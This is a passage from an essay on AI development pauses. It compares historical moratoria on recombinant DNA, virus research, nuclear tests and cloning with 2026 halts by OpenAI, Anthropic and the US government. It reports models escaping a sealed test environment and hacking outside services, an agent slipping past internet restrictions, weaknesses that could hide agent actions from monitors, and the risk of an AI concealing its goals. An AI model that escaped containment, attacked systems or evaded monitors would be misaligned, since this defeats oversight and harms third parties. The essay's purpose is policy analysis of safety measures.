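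A condition agreed in advance is also harder to weaken under pressure. Pachocki proposes that developers commit to a common limit and not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the present method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. If developers leave these questions until they are close to the limit, they will have to answer them under the pressure that agreeing in advance was meant to avoid.

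The opposite mistake is to set a standard that nobody can meet. Every technology carries some risk, so a demand for certainty would turn the pause into a permanent ban that nobody voted for. Matthew Barnett, a critic of pausing, fears that temporary halts can become indefinite in this way. An impossible standard also raises the chance of collapse in the waiting rule, because the parties might stop believing that the pause will ever end and prepare to leave it.

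Still, a standard may go unmet for ten years because nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, as MIRI expects, and not because the standard is too strict. To find out which is true, the parties could test the standard on AI that people already understand and control. If even a simple, harmless system failed, the standard would be at fault. If only the most powerful systems failed, the standard would probably be working.

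Investors may push less hard for early approval than expected. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced its delay. But that was one day's trading, and the delay was only six weeks. A delay of several years would cost shareholders far more.

### Small steps or one release

The parties could keep the limit where it is until they have a case for superintelligence and then remove it, or they could raise it a little at a time. Karnofsky's condition requires small steps, and OpenAI has tried something similar. In August 2026 it held back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs, and it resumed some paused workloads only after assessing each one. It restarted the large run on 28 August. In September an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot,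 and OpenAI paused its most capable models again.

The episode can support either side. Another failure occurred within weeks despite the evidence from August. But it was small, people noticed it, and they were able to stop, which might not be true after one large jump.

Small steps toward superintelligence help mainly because people can reverse a step that goes wrong. Suppose a single jump has a 30% chance of a serious hidden failure. If developers instead take ten steps that each have a 3% chance, the chance of at least one failure is still about 26%. If people notice and reverse two-thirds of the failures, the chance of one that isn't reversed is about 10%. This safeguard would not work against an AI that hid its goals until it was strong enough to act on them, because people would see nothing wrong in the early steps. Each step therefore needs enough time for people to search for hidden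 goals as well as watch for accidents.

Amodei's waiting period would provide a little of that time by barring a significantly more capable model from helping to build its successor for 60 to 90 days. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing the period to a nuclear reactor's control rod. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the responsible agency could extend it, and Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on its own.

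If AI went through four generations between expert level and superintelligence, waits of 60 to 90 days would add eight months to a year. That is far more than the two months in Plan A's default trajectory, but still much less than most supporters of a pause think the safety work needs. The agency's power to extend the waits would therefore matter more than their normal length.

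## How earlier pauses ended

Scientists and governments have paused research before, so there is some evidence on whether a pause can start, hold and end as planned. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, the critic who fears that temporary halts become indefinite, sorted technology moratoria into two groups. Some ended quickly, such as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA and the 2014 American pause on certain virus experiments. Others became lasting bans, such as the 1958 halt to nuclear tests and the moratoria on human cloning. He thought there was a considerable chance that an AI pause would also become a lasting ban. His division is useful but rough, since the virus pause he counted as quick lasted more than three years, and the nuclear halt he counted as lasting collapsed before there was a treaty.

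### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He put the experiment off after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria got out. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

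They wanted the halt to last until scientists understood the hazards better or could stop the molecules from spreading. They also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. The participants agreed to replace the halt with graded rules, under which riskier experiments needed stricter containment. For many experiments, researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these rules into formal guidelines in 1976. It began to relax them a few years later, as the work proved safer than people had feared.

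As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the halt, although nobody had the power to enforce it. Compliance was easier than it would be with AI because few laboratories could do the experiments, the scientists asking for the halt were leaders in the field, and it lasted only seven months. Researchers could also measure whether the weakened bacteria survived, whereas nobody can test in advance whether containment would hold a superintelligence.

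The scientists did not fully control how the dispute ended. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at local universities. The council let the work go ahead in early 1977, after a panel of residents recommended extra safeguards.

### Dangerous virus experiments

In gain-of-function experiments, researchers give a virus new abilities, sometimes making it more infectious or harmful, to learn how it might evolve. In 2011, it emerged that two teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to such work, but the halt lasted about a year.

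In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories that year, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. It asked scientists who already had such funding to pause their experiments voluntarily. NIH later exempted about half of the roughly twenty projects first affected.

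The pause was to last until the government had a policy for weighing the risks and benefits. Advisers held public meetings and commissioned a long risk assessment. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after 38 months, when the health department met that condition by adopting a framework for reviewing such experiments before funding them.

Officials could end the pause by adopting a review procedure, without showing that the experiments were safe. That made the condition achievable but left the argument about safety unsettled. Critics complained that the new panel reviewed very few projects and worked in secret, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause on dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a stricter policy. The second pause is a small piece of evidence for Katja Grace's view that one pause makes another easier, though it was needed partly because the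 first had ended with weak rules.

### Nuclear tests

The nuclear moratorium is the closest of these cases to a pause between rival powers. Public fear of radioactive fallout was growing, and in the summer of 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War concluded that they could detect most tests from a distance. The United States and Britain promised to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did too. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November and then stopped. While the three governments negotiated a treaty, the halt rested only on their separate promises, without inspections.

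The moratorium on nuclear testing held for almost three years. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which was not part of the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and it did so on 1 September. The United States followed two weeks later.

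According to the Arms Control Association's tally, the Soviet Union carried out 34 tests in 1958, none in 1959 or 1960, 59 in the last four months of 1961 and 79 in 1962. At its 1958 rate, it would have carried out 136 tests from 1959 to 1962, and it carried out 138. It had therefore made up its missed tests within sixteen months of resuming. The comparison is rough because both sides had rushed to test before the halt began. But it is the best historical example of what people fear about overhang, which is that a party can prepare during a pause and then catch up quickly.

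The treaty came in August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. It allowed underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to permit. The ban has no end date, so Barnett is right that it became permanent, but weapons development continued. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. France and China did not sign, and China was still testing in the atmosphere in 1980.

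### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within two weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning human beings and asked private laboratories to hold off. His bioethics commission concluded that trying to clone a child would be unsafe at the time. It recommended a law with an expiry date, so that Congress would have to reconsider the question after three to five years.

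Congress never passed the law, but other governments adopted lasting bans. A European treaty prohibited human cloning in 1998, and Britain outlawed reproductive cloning in 2001. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration calling on its members to prohibit human cloning. No birth of a cloned human has been confirmed.

The ban on human reproductive cloning has lasted partly because many people thought cloning a child would be wrong even if it were safe, so better techniques did not change their minds. Few people had much to gain from cloning, either. With recombinant DNA, by contrast, most objections concerned accidents, and a whole research field wanted to resume work.

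An AI pause would partly resemble both cases. Companies and governments would have far more reason to resume than biologists did in 1975, but some supporters would want to keep the pause for reasons that a safety case could not address, such as saving their jobs.

### Barnett's fear of an indefinite AI pause

Barnett gave a 10–50% chance that society would impose restrictions with no predictable end that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. Plan A almost fits that description, since it would delay superintelligence by about ten years and has no fixed term.

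He thought governments could ban advanced AI outright, regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it, or keep extending a pause meant to be short. His example is Germany, which suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and went on to abandon nuclear power. The example is weaker than it looks, because Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and had postponed the phase-out only a few months before the accident. The temporary halt mostly met the demands of an anti-nuclear movement that was already large.

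Barnett expected an AI pause to be extended by default. He did not see how developers could ever prove that a new system was safe to people who worry that AI might hide its intentions. The overhang would also grow each year, so ending the pause would look more dangerous the longer it lasted. This second point is a serious problem for Plan A, which deliberately builds up chips. A government could have good reasons to extend the pause every year and still end up worse off than if it had resumed early.

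Barnett also feared what it would take to enforce a long pause. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a ban on making chips raised their price elevenfold, that trend would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. Better algorithms would shorten this further. He cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given result in computer vision halved every nine months. If that rate applied to AI in general and continued during the ban, the two trends together would cancel the price increase in about two years. Eventually people could train dangerous AI almost anywhere, and he thought stopping them for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

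One reader replied that people and governments would almost certainly end the pause before they accepted totalitarianism. Barnett's own comparison of AI to tax havens gives this some support. He argued that tax havens survive because any country that defies the others gets rich, and he expected the rewards for breaking an AI pause to be far larger. If so, a pause is more likely to collapse early than to last forever. The same reader agreed that an indefinite pause was the wrong goal, but thought most of the benefit of campaigning for a pause would come from more limited measures.

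Another reader argued that a moratorium need not stop all progress. Experts could approve particular kinds of AI as they learned how to make them safe, much as countries can ban nuclear tests and still do laboratory work for nuclear power. But this reader also wanted permanent restrictions on anything that was not "pretty rigorously provably safe", which is close to what Barnett feared. Barnett answered that he would accept lasting rules for dangerous AI if people knew how to write them, but he objected to forbidding the technology until somebody met a standard that might be impossible.

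His police-state argument is strongest against a ban lasting many decades. Plan A's halt at expert level is meant to last about five years, while most of the relevant compute is still in large data centres that inspectors can find.

### OpenAI's halts in 2026

In 2026 AI companies began to pause parts of their own work, mainly because of security failures. In July, OpenAI was testing models without their usual safeguards in an environment that should have been sealed off from the internet. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the models got out and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved.

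OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives a second reason for slowing down: early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. By then, OpenAI had halted some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first so that this research would lose less time. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

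The September halt came after a model in training reached the internet again. The Associated Press reported at the time that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. The table compares the conditions for each halt with what the companies did, and includes Anthropic's November delay.

| What stopped | Condition for going on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
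| OpenAI, August: reward-based training of the latest models meant for release | More secure research systems and wider monitoring | Some training resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI, August: its largest planned training run | Evidence from smaller runs about behaviour and safeguards | Still on hold on 18 August, restarted ten days later |
| OpenAI, September: training of its most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | Resumed on 1 October, without internet access |
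| OpenAI, September: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Meeting the company's safety criteria | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic, November: first stage of training its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment | Due to start in January 2027 |

OpenAI did much of what it had promised, but most of these conditions describe work to do rather than a level of safety to reach. The company could therefore finish the work in August and still be wrong about how safe the result was. After the July incident, it had cut most of its models' possible routes to the internet but kept a few services for purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI had AI agents attack these services, the agents found weaknesses in almost every one.

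The September halt produced a clearer change. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses its agents had found and decided to train its most capable models without internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that the agents had found no route online that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This is a fairly low standard, since a determined agent might use a difficult route. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI will restore access when its safeguards justify it, and that the company has not explained which improvements would be enough.

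Outsiders could check very little of this before training restarted. OpenAI announced the October restart 22 days after it happened, twice the length of the halt. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood had themselves found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

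In August, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that some people online suspected companies might start to cite safety whenever a training run was going badly, because outsiders couldn't tell whether that was the real reason. The real incidents make that an unlikely explanation for OpenAI's halts, but a treaty would have to deal with the opposite problem, in which companies cite safety work as a reason to resume.

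OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to judge. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed the model to give itself more time to meet its safety criteria, then released the model's successor for professional use about seven weeks after news of the postponement. OpenAI may have fixed the faults in the newer model. But a company that abandons one model and releases the next has paused a product while its capabilities keep improving. Exame adds that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep future models inside the companies or stop training more advanced ones, though neither had announced such a decision for its whole next generation of models.

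### Anthropic's halts

Some of Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability. A training environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks, so the company could stop the risky ones and continue with the rest.

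The November delay was different because no incident caused it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also held back the general release of new frontier models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), during the delay the company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, planned to move more than 100 other employees, and dealt with over 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Smaller research runs continued, which Amodei admits will make up for some of the delay.

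These costs are real, but it is difficult to know how large they are. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when it is ready. The blogger still accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Securities law therefore gave outsiders some reason to believe in the delay, although no AI inspector had checked it.

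Amodei adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Here too, only Anthropic can judge whether the condition is met.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

According to The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026), the Department of Commerce ordered the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out. Officials believed users could bypass the model's safeguards and use it to help with cyberattacks. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone.

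Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* quotes Anthropic's objection. Anthropic said it had seen the technique find only a few minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find. It warned that government treatment of every company in this way would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The objection is reasonable if Anthropic described the facts accurately, but the company was not a neutral judge of its own model.

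The department lifted the restrictions after negotiations, and access to Fable 5 began to return on 1 July. The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается* cites a Politico report that Anthropic agreed to detect risks better, cooperate with the government on new releases and report malicious use. Happy Mag's *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown* adds that the company installed new filters against the behaviour that had worried officials. Anthropic also promised to help develop a way for the industry to handle serious safety problems without shutting products down completely. Access to Mythos 5 remained largely restricted to approved organisations.

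Much like the virus pause, the suspension ended when a review process replaced the halt, but after 19 days instead of 38 months. It was the only one of these halts in which someone other than the developer decided when to resume. However, it was nearly the reverse of a pause at expert level, because it restricted use and not training.

### What carries over to a pause at expert level

A halt can start quickly when only a few people have to agree to it. The Department of Commerce reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Berg and his colleagues stopped a line of research with a letter. Stopping was usually easier than agreeing on rules for starting again, which took months or years. Governments that want an AI pause to end on time should therefore write those rules before it begins.

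None of these pauses held a whole field at a fixed level of ability. Biologists could continue most of their work in 1974, the nuclear powers kept improving their weapons through underground tests, and the cloning ban covers one use of a technique that scientists still apply to animals. In 2026 each company paused on its own, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's halt. So these cases give almost no direct evidence on whether governments could keep every developer below one limit for five years.

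Earlier pauses give some evidence about Barnett's fear that a pause would become permanent. The AI halts of 2026 that have ended were all over within weeks, so there is more reason to worry that they were too short. But the companies were losing money every day and could restart whenever they chose, whereas a law stays in force until somebody changes it. Clinton's bioethics commission wanted an expiry date for this reason, but an AI limit that lapsed automatically might end just when the danger was greatest. A treaty could instead set a date by which its members must publish the evidence and vote, with the limit remaining until they agreed to raise it.

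The AI Futures Project now wants a pause before a treaty. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate something like Plan A or Plan S. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so he considers Anthropic's steps far too little.

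The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing is the nearest precedent for an American AI halt, since the nuclear powers also stopped first and negotiated afterwards. The moratorium lasted long enough to negotiate a treaty, but it broke down before they finished one. The Soviet Union could prepare new tests in secret because no inspectors were present. In an American halt, inspectors would need to enter both countries' data centres early in the talks, because AI developers could make up lost time much faster than the Soviet Union did.
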